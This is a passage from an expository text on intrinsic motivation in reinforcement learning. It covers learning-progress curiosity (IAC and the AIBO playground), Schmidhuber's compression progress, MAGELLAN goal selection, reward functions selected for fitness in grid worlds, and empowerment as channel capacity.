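Suppose instead that the robot watches a leaf blowing in the wind, where its average error is 49, and then turns to a white wall, where its average error is 1.5. Its error has fallen by 47.5, but it has learned nothing about the leaf or the wall. Similarly, Oudeyer and colleagues expected a robot in front of their television's static to get stuck opening and closing its eyes, because closing them replaces an unpredictable picture with a black one. Whether it would get stuck depends on how the reward counts the rise in error when the robot opens its eyes, which is as large as the fall when it closes them. Either way, swings of this size would hide the much smaller changes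 that come from learning.

The natural solution is to compare each error with earlier errors in similar situations. After closing its eyes, the robot should compare its error with the one it made the last time they were closed. But nobody has told it which situations are similar. It starts with only a stream of sensor readings and motor commands, with no labels to separate gripping an object from making a noise at someone, so it has to work out the categories while it learns.

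### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues called their solution Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC). They described it as a drive, like the drive to maintain a food level, except that what must be maintained is learning progress.

At each step, the robot predicts its next sensor readings from its current ones and the motor settings it is considering. In the experiments, it found the most similar combination of readings and settings in its memory and predicted the same result. After acting, the robot stores the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings as the error.

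The robot starts with a single region that contains all its experiences. When a region holds more than a set number of them (50 in the 2004 version), the robot splits it in two by choosing one sensor or motor value and a cutting point, such as "head turned further left than 0.35". It chooses the cut that makes the results within each half as alike as possible. Each half gets its own predictor and its own list of errors, which starts as a copy of the parent region's list.

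Learning progress in a region is the fall in its average error:

$$LP(t) = \bar{E}(t-\tau) - \bar{E}(t)$$

*Ē*(*t*) is the mean of the region's most recent errors, and *Ē*(*t* − τ) is the same mean τ visits earlier. The smoothing parameter was typically 25 and τ was typically 15. Time *t* counts only the robot's visits to that region, so if the robot leaves a toy and comes back an hour later, the comparison resumes where it stopped.

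Finally, the robot lists its possible actions, or a sample of them if there are too many, and finds the region each would fall into. It assumes that progress in each region will continue at the last measured rate and chooses the action with the highest expected progress. Sometimes it acts at random instead, which lets it discover progress in regions it has been neglecting.

Take three regions with invented errors, and compare the average of the latest four with the average of the four before:

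| Region | Earlier errors | Latest errors | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wall (already learned) | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| Leaf in the wind (unlearnable) | 40, 60, 45, 55 | 58, 42, 56, 40 | 50 − 49 = 1 |
| Rolling ball (being learned) | 40, 36, 32, 28 | 24, 20, 16, 12 | 34 − 18 = 16 |

The robot will play with the ball. If the reward were the error itself, it would watch the leaf instead. The leaf's score of 1 is due to chance. Averaging over more errors would make such chance effects smaller, but the robot would also take longer to detect real progress. Once the errors for the ball level off, the ball's score falls to zero too, and pushing it the same way no longer earns a reward.

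Oudeyer and colleagues first tried IAC on a simulated robot with two wheels and a sound generator, in a room with a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one frequency band made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Sounds in a second band made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in a third band made the toy stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels. The robot could learn to predict this too, but it was harder.

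After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it. Later it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy and began varying its wheel speeds, while mostly avoiding the unpredictable band. Over 100 runs, it learned the difficult but learnable part about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and its final predictions were slightly better. The random robot was ahead at first because a third of its actions fell in the useful band while the IAC robot was still exploring the easy one. Another robot, which always chose the action with the largest expected error, spent its time on situations with nothing to learn.

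### The Playground Experiment

For the main experiment, the team put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys, including one it could bite and one it could bash with its leg. It could turn its head, bash, or crouch and bite in the direction it was facing, but it couldn't walk. It controlled these movements with five numbers. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something in front of it was swinging.

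At the start, the robot had no information about how its movements affected its sensors. Biting had no effect unless the robot was facing the right toy, and it could detect the effect of a bash only if it hit the toy while looking at it. Random actions would almost never produce either result.

In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot first acted at random. It then stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head. Next it spent a period biting in every direction, then another bashing in every direction, without aiming at a toy. It then went back to looking, this time around one of the objects, and learned how the object left and re-entered its view. After that it bit the biteable toy often and successfully in two separate periods, and finally it learned to bash the other toy.

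Each run on the real robot took nearly a day, so the team did only a few. To get more data, they recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and their results, trained a model to predict the results from the actions, and ran IAC 200 times on the model. In 34 per cent of these runs, the robot began with a period of just looking, then went on to both biting and bashing, doing each first without aiming and later at the right toy. Most runs fitted this pattern if the initial period of looking was not required. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78 per cent. Biting usually came before bashing, but in some runs bashing came first.

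The team considers 34 per cent high because so many other sequences are possible, which is a looser standard than comparing the figure with how often the sequence would arise by chance. The results better support the claim that a robot can organise its learning into stages without its designers setting a task or schedule, although the designers did influence what the stages would be. Looking uses two of the robot's motor settings, biting three and bashing four, and the robot usually took them up in that order. With a more complicated bite and a simpler bash, it would probably have learned to bash first.

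*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes a version with a second robot that imitated the learner's sounds. It also reports a simulated vocal tract for which learning progress determined whether it explored its own sounds or imitated a caretaker's. It hardly imitated at first, because the caretaker's sounds were too difficult for it to make progress with, but it began to imitate as its control improved. Human infants go through a similar change. The resemblance shows that a drive for progress could produce such a sequence, but other mechanisms could too, and the 2007 paper states that the AIBO system "is not a model of human development".

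### Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress

IAC measures progress by the size of a prediction error. Schmidhuber later generalised his 1991 idea to a measure based on data compression. A model that captures a regularity in the agent's experience lets the agent store that experience in fewer bits, because it only has to record the model and the cases where the model was wrong. The reward is the number of bits that learning saves:

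$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Here *h*ₜ₊₁ is the agent's whole history up to time *t* + 1, *p*ₜ is its old model and *p*ₜ₊₁ is its new one. *C* is the number of bits needed to store the history with a given model, including the bits for the model itself. The reward compares the two models on the same history, so the agent can't earn it by moving to easier data, as it did with the leaf and the wall.

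This also fixes the flaw in Oudeyer and Kaplan's information gain formula, which could penalize a robot for correcting a mistake. Suppose the robot that believed a fair coin would land heads nine times in ten sees 100 tosses with 50 heads. Under its old belief, an efficient code uses about 0.15 bits for each head and 3.32 bits for each tail, or about 174 bits in total. Once the robot knows the coin is fair, the same tosses take 1 bit each, or 100 bits in total. The reward is therefore about 74 bits if the two beliefs take the same space to store.

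The agent gets no reward for watching static, because no model can compress it, or for watching a dark room once it has learned that the room stays dark. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent finds red boxes that each contain a new, easily learned pattern, and blue boxes that contain noise. It can learn to open the next red box even though it has never seen what is inside. He extends the account to science, music and jokes. On his view, we enjoy a new melody while we are still discovering its regularities, and get bored with it once we know them all.

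Oudeyer's group and Schmidhuber criticised each other's methods. Oudeyer and colleagues objected that Schmidhuber's 1991 system measured progress by testing the predictor on the same event before and after learning from it. A predictor that memorises everything could reproduce a frame of static perfectly the second time and seem to have made progress. IAC avoids this problem because each stored error comes from a prediction made before the robot knew the result. Schmidhuber replied that he had designed the 1991 system so that random changes would cancel out, and that his later theory tests models on the entire history. Counting the bits a model uses also deals with memorising, because a model that stores the static takes up as much space as the static.

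However, the full theory is impractical. No general method can find the shortest description of a set of data, and testing every new model on all past experience takes longer as that experience accumulates. Schmidhuber's programs used only parts of the history. He criticized IAC for planning only one step ahead, which leads it to choose a small immediate reward over many large later ones. Oudeyer's group had deliberately accepted this limitation to keep the results easy to interpret, and had arranged for the toys to come to rest after every action so that planning further ahead would matter less.

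A narrower definition follows from the theory. For Schmidhuber, intrinsic reward is novelty or surprise "measured by the improvements of the world model". It must also be independent of external reward, by which he means reward from the environment for goals such as getting food or avoiding a wall. He uses this second condition to exclude four things that other researchers might call intrinsic:

- the secondary rewards that a learning algorithm passes back to the actions leading up to an external reward
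- internal adjustments that only help the algorithm find external reward faster
- rewards for reaching subgoals, if the system keeps those subgoals because they lead to external reward
- reward functions that a search process selects because they help an agent gain external reward

The last exclusion seems to rule out human curiosity, which evolved because it helped people survive. Schmidhuber accepts that it evolved this way but says it still counts as intrinsic motivation because it now operates independently of external reward. By the same reasoning, a robot's reward function should also count once the search that produced it is over, but he says it doesn't.

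The condition about improving a model excludes more of Oudeyer and Kaplan's list, including their familiarity motivation, because a robot that keeps facing a white wall improves no model. He is less strict about raw prediction error, which his typology includes among the measures that earlier systems used to indicate learning progress. He warns that it may fail when errors are high but nothing can be learned.

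Schmidhuber also sees no essential difference between progress in knowledge and progress in competence. He argues that we test both by comparing an expected result with an actual one, and that a robot trying to reach a goal is in effect predicting that its actions will get it there. Even so, an agent that chooses its own goals can measure its progress simply by how often it succeeds.

### Language-model agents that choose their own goals

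Autotelic agents set their own goals and learn to reach them. Language makes it easy to describe goals to such an agent, but it also produces far more goals than the agent has time to practise. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Gaven, Carta and colleagues, including Oudeyer, used learning progress to choose which goals to practise.

The agent is a large language model that acts in Little-Zoo, a world described entirely in text. It reads a description of its situation and an instruction, then chooses actions. It receives a reward of 1 if it carries out the instruction within a fixed number of steps, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model. Learning progress determines which goal the agent practises next, but it isn't part of this reward.

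Ideally, the agent would choose the goal *g* on which further practice will most increase its probability of success. It can't know that in advance, so it uses its recent progress as a guide. Measuring even past progress is difficult when there are many goals. The agent could stop regularly and test itself on every goal, but that takes too long. It could instead update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but then it would miss improvement that comes from practising other goals. An expert could sort the goals into groups that share an estimate, but might group them badly.

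MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to estimate the agent's probability of success, *C*(*g*), from the wording of the goal and the starting situation. It learns from the results of recent attempts. The system also keeps older versions of the estimator and computes

$$ALP(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

Absolute learning progress is the size of the change in the agent's estimated competence at a goal, whether that estimate rises or falls. The agent therefore practises a goal it is forgetting as often as one it is learning at the same rate. Suppose its estimated competence has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 for feeding a rabbit, fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 for feeding a lion, and stayed at 1 for picking up a cup. The scores are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so when the agent chooses by score, it practises feeding the rabbit four times as often as feeding the lion. It also chooses some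 goals at random. At first it chooses all of them this way, but the share later falls to one in five.

Unlike earlier methods, the estimator can learn to treat similar goals alike. If the agent gets better at feeding rabbits, its estimate for feeding deer can rise before it has tried to feed one. Gaven and colleagues found that this worked poorly when they kept the language model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, so the similarities between goals that the model had already learned weren't enough.

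They compared MAGELLAN with four other ways of estimating progress, which used either regular testing or updates through practice, each with and without groups of goals chosen by an expert. They report that the agent mastered all the goals in Little-Zoo with MAGELLAN, whereas the earlier methods failed unless they had extensive expert knowledge. MAGELLAN did about as well as a method with expert-chosen groups, and it was the only method that let the agent fully master a large set of goals that changed during training. The team built Little-Zoo with hidden families of related goals to test this kind of generalisation, so the advantage may be smaller where it is harder to tell from the wording of goals which skills they share.

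MAGELLAN also complicates Oudeyer and Kaplan's condition about meaning. The quantity it estimates, a change in the probability of success, is defined the same way whatever the goal is about. But the estimate depends on the language model's knowledge of what words mean, which MAGELLAN uses to connect rabbits with deer. The agent also selects from goals that the researchers supply rather than inventing its own, so it lacks part of what "autotelic" is supposed to cover.

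Other language-model agents propose their own tasks, but without a measure of progress to guide them. *Is this machine playing?* describes Voyager, which explores Minecraft by asking a language model what to attempt next and saves the programs that work. It also describes a 2025 system by Nachkov and colleagues that proposes its own tasks and keeps notes in files, although its designers built task generation in as a separate step. A language model may not choose goals as a human learner would, as the title of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) indicates. Several experiments that Gaven and colleagues cite suggest that people monitor their own learning progress when they are free to choose what to explore.

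A language model could also forecast how practice will affect a different learner. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) sets up this problem in the survival game Craftax. The learner is a single policy that practises one goal at a time, with up to 4,096 steps per attempt and a reward only for success. The language model receives a description of the goals and the learner, and is warned not to assume that the learner can reason in language or already knows how the game works. An accurate forecast could help when the learner has no record of past progress, such as on a goal it has never tried.

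Past progress can also mislead when an agent needs a few attempts to adapt to each new task. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which studies agents that practise self-imposed goals, notes that researchers usually calculate learning progress from immediate performance, before the agent has adapted. An agent that still fails its first attempt but now succeeds on its third instead of its tenth would seem to have made no progress. The paper suggests measuring progress after adaptation, but leaves this to future work.

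## Reward functions selected for fitness

Schmidhuber and Oudeyer's group each began with a quantity, such as the fall in prediction error, and argued that an agent should find it rewarding. Barto, the computer scientist Satinder Singh and the psychologist Richard Lewis instead asked which reward function would serve a learning animal best over its lifetime, and then looked at whether that function included anything like curiosity or play.

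### A critic inside the organism

In reinforcement learning, the critic is whatever computes the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, redrew the usual diagram to put the critic inside the animal or robot. They split the learning component's environment into an external part, the outside world, and an internal part, which contains the critic. The muscles also belong to the internal part, because the learning component only decides to move and the body carries it out.

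Barto explains that a pat on the head, drinking when thirsty, or recalling a memory can trigger a reward signal. Oudeyer and Kaplan classed fear of parental punishment as an external motivation, but on this view even a punishment works only through a signal that the child's own brain computes.

Barto also rejects separating the two kinds of motivation by what triggers the signal, with external events producing extrinsic rewards and internal events producing intrinsic ones. How rewarding food is depends on the animal's hunger, which is internal, and curiosity usually needs something external to be curious about, such as the puzzle given to Harlow's monkeys.

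Singh and his colleagues treated intrinsic reward as primary, meaning built in from the start of life. They also rejected equating it with secondary reward, for the same reasons that had defeated Hull's defenders. They therefore had to explain why evolution would produce a reward for play, which provides no food.

### One search inside another

Their answer involves two searches. During its life, an agent searches for good behaviour using whatever reward function it has. The second search, over many lives, is for a good reward function, and each candidate is scored by fitness, a number that measures how well a whole life went. The agent learns only from its reward, not from the fitness score.

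Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper from 2010, define the optimal reward function as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\bigl\{F(h)\bigr\}$$

*A* is the agent, including its learning method and all its limitations. 𝓡 is the set of reward functions to search, and *r* is one of them. *E* is an environment drawn at random from a distribution *P*. The history *h* is the full record of what the agent observes and does in *E* while learning from *r*. The fitness function *F* turns that history into one number, such as the number of meals eaten. The two 𝔼 symbols average this number, first over the possible histories in one environment and then over environments. The "arg max" selects the reward function with the highest average.

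Suppose an agent may be born in a forest or a desert, and there are two candidate reward functions. With the first, the agent eats 100 meals in the forest and 40 in the desert. With the second, it eats 80 in either. If the two environments are equally likely, the second function is better, with an average of 80 meals against 70. If nine agents in ten are born in the forest, the first is better, with an average of 94 meals against 80. The best reward function therefore depends on the environments an agent is likely to meet. Barto concludes that no single principle is likely to account for all intrinsic motivation.

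The formula allows any reward that the agent can compute from its own history. One candidate could reward the agent for food, another for learning progress and a third for an increase in mutual information. The search would compare them only by the fitness they produce, so the framework does not distinguish information-theoretic rewards from other kinds.

The set of candidate reward functions must include a fitness-based one, which translates fitness directly into reward, for example by giving a reward of 1 for each meal. The selected function can therefore never do worse than that one. An experiment is needed to find out whether it does better, and what it rewards.

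### Food that requires water

The 2009 paper tested this in a simulated six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Food was in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between agents but stayed the same for each agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating relieved hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink the agent had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

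The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. The team tested 3,240 reward functions. For each one, they ran the learning algorithm with several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result, so that a good reward function would not score badly because of poor settings.

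The winning reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. It gave 1.0 when the agent had just eaten while thirsty and 0.5 when it had just eaten while not thirsty. Because the agent was hungry nearly all the time, the two negative numbers mattered most, and their difference amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Many reward functions beat the best fitness-based one, and all of them penalised thirst. However, some reward functions penalised thirst so heavily that the agent did not eat often enough. Singh and colleagues show the margins only as curves, but report that the differences between types of reward were significant (*p* < 10⁻⁵).

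The fitness-based reward in this comparison could assign one number to having eaten and any other number to everything else. A simpler version, which had to assign 0 to everything else, did very poorly, probably because it couldn't penalize hungry steps. The agent initially estimates the value of every action at about zero. With a small penalty for each hungry step, its estimate for any action it tries soon falls below zero, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. The penalty therefore makes the agent explore, even though the reward function never refers to exploration.

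### Boxes that hold food

In the second experiment, which both papers report, the agent had to get its food from two boxes in different corners of the same grid. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped once the box was fully open, so the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, while the box was half-open. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Each meal again added one point of fitness.

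The team searched 54,000 reward functions that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the boxes supplied food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The agent could not gain fitness during that half, so its actions then could help only through what it learned.

| Agent's situation | Food throughout: winner | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: winner | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
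|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
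| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was available throughout, the winning reward function gave the agent a reward for opening a box, whether or not it then ate. When food came late, the winner gave a negative reward in every hungry state, but the reward was -0.01 instead of -0.05 at the moment the agent opened a box. That difference was enough to make the agent practise on empty boxes. When food appeared, this agent immediately began eating at nearly its full rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

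The winning reward functions also gave a higher reward for eating when both boxes were open. An agent with such a reward ran back and forth between the boxes, whereas the fitness-based agent mostly waited near one box for it to close. A box took ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually took fewer, so running back and forth produced more meals.

Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that this behaviour would increase fitness, and they included the state of the boxes in the search so that it could find a reward for playing with them. The experiment therefore shows that selection for fitness can produce a reward for play, but not how often this would happen in worlds that were not designed for it.

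Agents with some of the lower-scoring reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how, because an agent may collect the rewards for subgoals without reaching the goal. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write reward functions by hand. Their best-scoring reward functions avoided this problem because the search had rejected thousands of alternatives.

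In both grid worlds, the reward function captured what stayed the same from one life to the next, such as food coming in boxes. Each agent had to learn where its own boxes were. Barto expects evolution to work the same way. Animals might evolve a reward for approaching the kind of place where food tends to be, but not for approaching a particular spot unless generation after generation fed there.

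### A forager with a faulty model

The 2010 paper adds an experiment with a more sophisticated learner that builds a model of its world and plans ahead. The agent ran for 10,000 steps in three parallel corridors of three squares each. A worm lay at the closed end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see the worm only when it was on the same square.

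The planner assumed that its current observations contained everything relevant, but they did not include which corridors it had just checked. With a reward only for eating, the agent ate about one worm in its whole life. Roughly speaking, this happened because, after the first worm, the agent's model gave some chance of finding food where it had just eaten. The model also assumed that untried actions would leave the agent where it was, so nothing else looked promising. Each fruitless visit lowered the estimated chance of food but never to zero, so the agent kept returning to the same place, although the next worm was always somewhere else.

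The search could combine the reward for eating with a second reward for doing something the agent had not done recently:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

φ_F is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The count *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took action *a* in state *s*. The bracketed term is 0 if the agent did so one step ago and 0.9 if it did so ten steps ago. The two β weights determine how much each part matters.

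| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Agents with the best reward function ate about 376 times as many worms as agents rewarded directly for fitness, and nearly seven times as many as agents that moved at random. This function gives a reward of about 0.89 for an action the agent has not taken for ten steps, which is six times the reward for eating. The small reward for eating was still necessary, because without it the agent would have had no reason to eat a worm it had found, except as one more action to try.

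### Why limited agents gain from a different reward

An agent with perfect knowledge would not need a reward for exploring. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, cited by Barto and by Singh and colleagues, asked why people value anything other than successful descendants. They argued that someone who fully understood the causes and probabilities in the world would do best by caring only about descendants, but that anyone else benefits from valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

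Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea that a separate reward makes up for an agent's limits. They replaced fitness with the designer's objective and asked whether an artificial agent should have the same goals as its designer. In one experiment, the forager could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never needed to plan more than eight steps, and when it could plan at least that far, it did as well with the designer's objective as with any other reward. With no planning at all, it acted randomly and the reward made no difference. Between these extremes, a reward that included recency helped considerably, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further.

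When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again and ran the experiment for 200,000 steps, the agent with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step. Another agent, which kept track of the corridors it had already checked, ate 0.1153. So the agent rewarded for recency ate roughly two thirds as many worms as the one with a better memory, even though its model was still faulty. The researchers conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's objective.

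Finding such a reward can take a lot of computation. Comparing 54,000 reward functions over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion simulated steps, even before varying the learning settings. Outside a simulation, there may also be no explicit fitness function to score, which is partly why stand-ins for fitness such as empowerment are appealing. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the existing results "weak mitigation" of limited computation because they show only that better reward functions exist.

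In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that uses an agent's experience to improve its reward function during its lifetime. The method repeatedly makes small changes to the reward function in the direction that should best serve the designer's objective. Such a reward function doesn't fit the biological picture of a primary reward fixed before birth, but it also differs from a secondary reward, which is a prediction of future rewards.

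### A continuum instead of a boundary

Singh and colleagues conclude from their experiments that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. They find "no hard and fast features" in the computation itself that separate the two. A reward is more extrinsic the more directly the behaviour it rewards contributes to fitness, so rewards for eating are towards the extrinsic end and rewards for playing with boxes, which contributes indirectly, are towards the intrinsic end.

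Barto compares this with the difference between applied and basic research. Applied research aims at an identifiable result. Basic research can be just as useful in the long run, but nobody knows in advance when or how. It may be hard to tell the two apart by watching a scientist at work.

The continuum also explains why the usual examples of intrinsic motivation involve novelty and surprise. Both depend on an agent's memories and expectations, and the mechanisms that form these change little from one generation to the next. Evolution can therefore select rewards that use these mechanisms, even if each generation finds food in a different place. Barto treats dependence on internal information as a common result of selection, not as what makes a reward intrinsic.

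However, placing activities on a continuum requires a measure of how indirectly they lead to evolutionary success. Barto describes the path to that success as longer, more complex and less certain for intrinsically motivated activities than for extrinsically motivated ones, but these properties can vary separately. Practising on an empty box reliably brings a benefit, but only thousands of steps later, whereas looking into a corridor may bring one immediately or not at all. The framework does not specify which of the two is more indirect.

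The team's own labels illustrate the difficulty. The headings of the 2009 paper label the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Neither drinking nor opening a box adds fitness by itself, and the agent needs to do both to eat. When the boxes always contain food, the agent can eat one step after opening one, but after drinking it still has to walk to the food. If a less direct link to fitness makes a reward more intrinsic, the reward for water should be the more intrinsic of the two. The labels seem to follow the everyday view that thirst is a bodily need and handling objects is play.

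### Baldassarre's bodily and brain events

The psychologist and roboticist Gianluca Baldassarre proposed a definition that fits this everyday view better. It describes a drive by both its function and how it operates. The function of hunger is to keep the body supplied with energy, and it operates by detecting a shortage. Neither description determines the other, since an animal might eat because it is short of energy or because the food tastes good, and both would keep it supplied.

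In *What are intrinsic motivations?*, Baldassarre (2011) links extrinsic motivations to behaviour that directly increases fitness, and intrinsic motivations to acquiring knowledge and skills that contribute to fitness only later. He also argues that extrinsic motivations produce learning signals from events in the regulation of the body, while intrinsic motivations produce them from events within the brain itself. Santucci, Caligiore and colleagues, including Baldassarre, similarly describe intrinsic motivations as operating without direct biological pressure or feedback.

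The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, may provide an example. Baldassarre and colleagues report that it can detect new items and new combinations of familiar ones, and that this can trigger dopamine release, which affects learning in the hippocampus and elsewhere. The signal depends on what the animal remembers rather than on a shortage in its body. They caution that most of this research had other aims, so neuroscience does not yet fully explain intrinsic motivation.

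Baldassarre's view of what intrinsic motivation is for is close to the continuum, but it requires an activity's indirect contribution to fitness to come through knowledge or skill. The reward for drinking water is therefore extrinsic, because drinking relieves a bodily need, while the reward for practising on empty boxes is intrinsic, because practice builds a skill that the agent uses later.

The box reward does not fit the second half of his definition, though. The critic computes it from the agent's hunger and the visible state of the boxes, using a fixed table of numbers. The reward doesn't measure what the agent knows or how well it can open a box, so an expert gets the same reward for each opening as a beginner. We can call the reward intrinsic because its purpose is to support learning, but not because of how it operates.

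### Hunger, curiosity and an exploration bonus

Both definitions class hunger as extrinsic, though the continuum does so less firmly. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even sex only predicts evolutionary success and that, strictly speaking, every primary reward could therefore count as intrinsic. Baldassarre (2012) avoids this problem by asking what the signal measures, but has difficulty with motives that don't correct a bodily shortage. He describes extrinsic motivations as serving homeostatic regulation, which keeps bodily conditions within safe limits, and his examples include escaping predators and reproducing as well as finding food and water. A well-fed animal that runs from a predator is protecting its body, but it isn't restoring anything to its normal level.

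Curiosity is typically intrinsic on both definitions, but its position on the continuum depends on the agent's environment. If new places often contain food, curiosity contributes to fitness within a few steps, whereas if knowledge becomes useful only much later, it contributes indirectly. A change of surroundings could therefore move an agent along the continuum even if its reward function and behaviour stayed the same. Baldassarre's definition depends on whether the signal comes from the agent's own knowledge, which a change of surroundings would not alter.

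An exploration bonus is a reward that a designer adds for trying things the agent has neglected. Barto counts Richard Sutton's 1991 bonus as a form of intrinsic reward. The forager's recency-based reward closely resembles it. If the designer's objective replaces fitness on the continuum, such a bonus is on the intrinsic side because trying a neglected action doesn't meet the objective by itself. Schmidhuber would exclude it if the designer or a search had selected it because it helps the agent gain external reward.

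Baldassarre's two criteria classify the forager's bonus differently. The bonus is intrinsic in how it operates, because it depends on a record of the agent's own past actions, which is the robot's equivalent of an event within the brain. But its function is closer to extrinsic. The agent gains no lasting knowledge by checking a corridor, since the next worm appears at random at the end of one of the other two, and the bonus leads the agent to its next meal much as hunger would.

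Designers often want a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and a shaping reward does this. It has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its actions are, and it wears off as experience replaces those estimates. But Singh and colleagues point out that intrinsic rewards in psychology last as long as the reward from food. The forager's bonus also has to last, because an agent that stopped exploring would get stuck at the end of a corridor again.

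The forager's bonus would be intrinsic under Oudeyer and Kaplan's 2008 definition, because it depends on how the present action compares with remembered ones, regardless of what any of them achieves. The reward for opening boxes would not be, because its table of numbers would reward different events if an engineer swapped the channels that carry information about the boxes and the agent's hunger. The most playful behaviour in these experiments therefore comes from a reward that the definition excludes.

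## Empowerment, or control measured as channel capacity

Singh and colleagues could compare thousands of reward functions because they had a fitness score for every simulated life. An animal can't look up such a score, and it can't learn from a mistake that kills it. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a stand-in for fitness that any animal or robot could use during its life. They called it empowerment, and it measures how much influence an agent could have over what it will later perceive.

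Klyubin and colleagues looked for what several kinds of advantage have in common. A person with money can do more things, a high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and Othello players do better if they keep more moves available. An agent that doesn't know what it will need should therefore prefer situations in which it could do many different things. Homeostatic regulation also guides behaviour, but each species needs its own list of bodily conditions to control, and Klyubin and colleagues wanted one measure for every species.

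An agent with a hundred actions has no control if it perceives the same result from all of them, so counting the available actions would not be enough. In *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv discuss how to decide whether two results differ. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right for someone who notices only the book, but not for someone who also feels which hand moved. They count only differences that the agent's own sensors can register. A neurosurgeon may see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

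### Treating actions as messages

A communication channel, such as a telephone line, carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, and noise can change the signal on the way. The channel's capacity is the highest mutual information between the sent and received signals that any distribution of sent signals could achieve.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as both sender and receiver. It sends a sequence of actions into the world and receives a sensor reading when the sequence ends. Its body and surroundings play the part of the telephone line. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

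$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

Here *A* is the sequence of *n* actions that starts at time *t*, *S* is the sensor reading *n* steps later, and *p* gives the probability of choosing each sequence.

Because of the "max", empowerment depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does. If an agent always presses the left side of a working two-sided button, the mutual information between its presses and the lamps is 0, but its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could press either side and see the difference.

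Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, stress that the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity is not the agent's policy. The agent uses it only to calculate the empowerment of its present situation. For the button, the distribution is to press each side half of the time, but the agent never has to do this. An agent driven by empowerment tries to reach situations where empowerment is high. The simplest method, which Salge and colleagues call greedy, is to predict the result of each action and choose the action that leads to the highest empowerment. Such an agent might walk to the middle of a room and stay there, whereas one that followed the capacity-achieving distribution would keep wandering to use all its options.

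Channel capacity also separates the effects of an agent's actions from correlations. Suppose a robot raises its arm every morning just before sunrise. Its arm movements share information with the light on its camera, although the arm has no effect on the sun. To calculate empowerment, we imagine that the robot raises its arm at times unrelated to anything else. The arm movements then share no information with the light, so the sunrise adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

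### From reachable cells to bits

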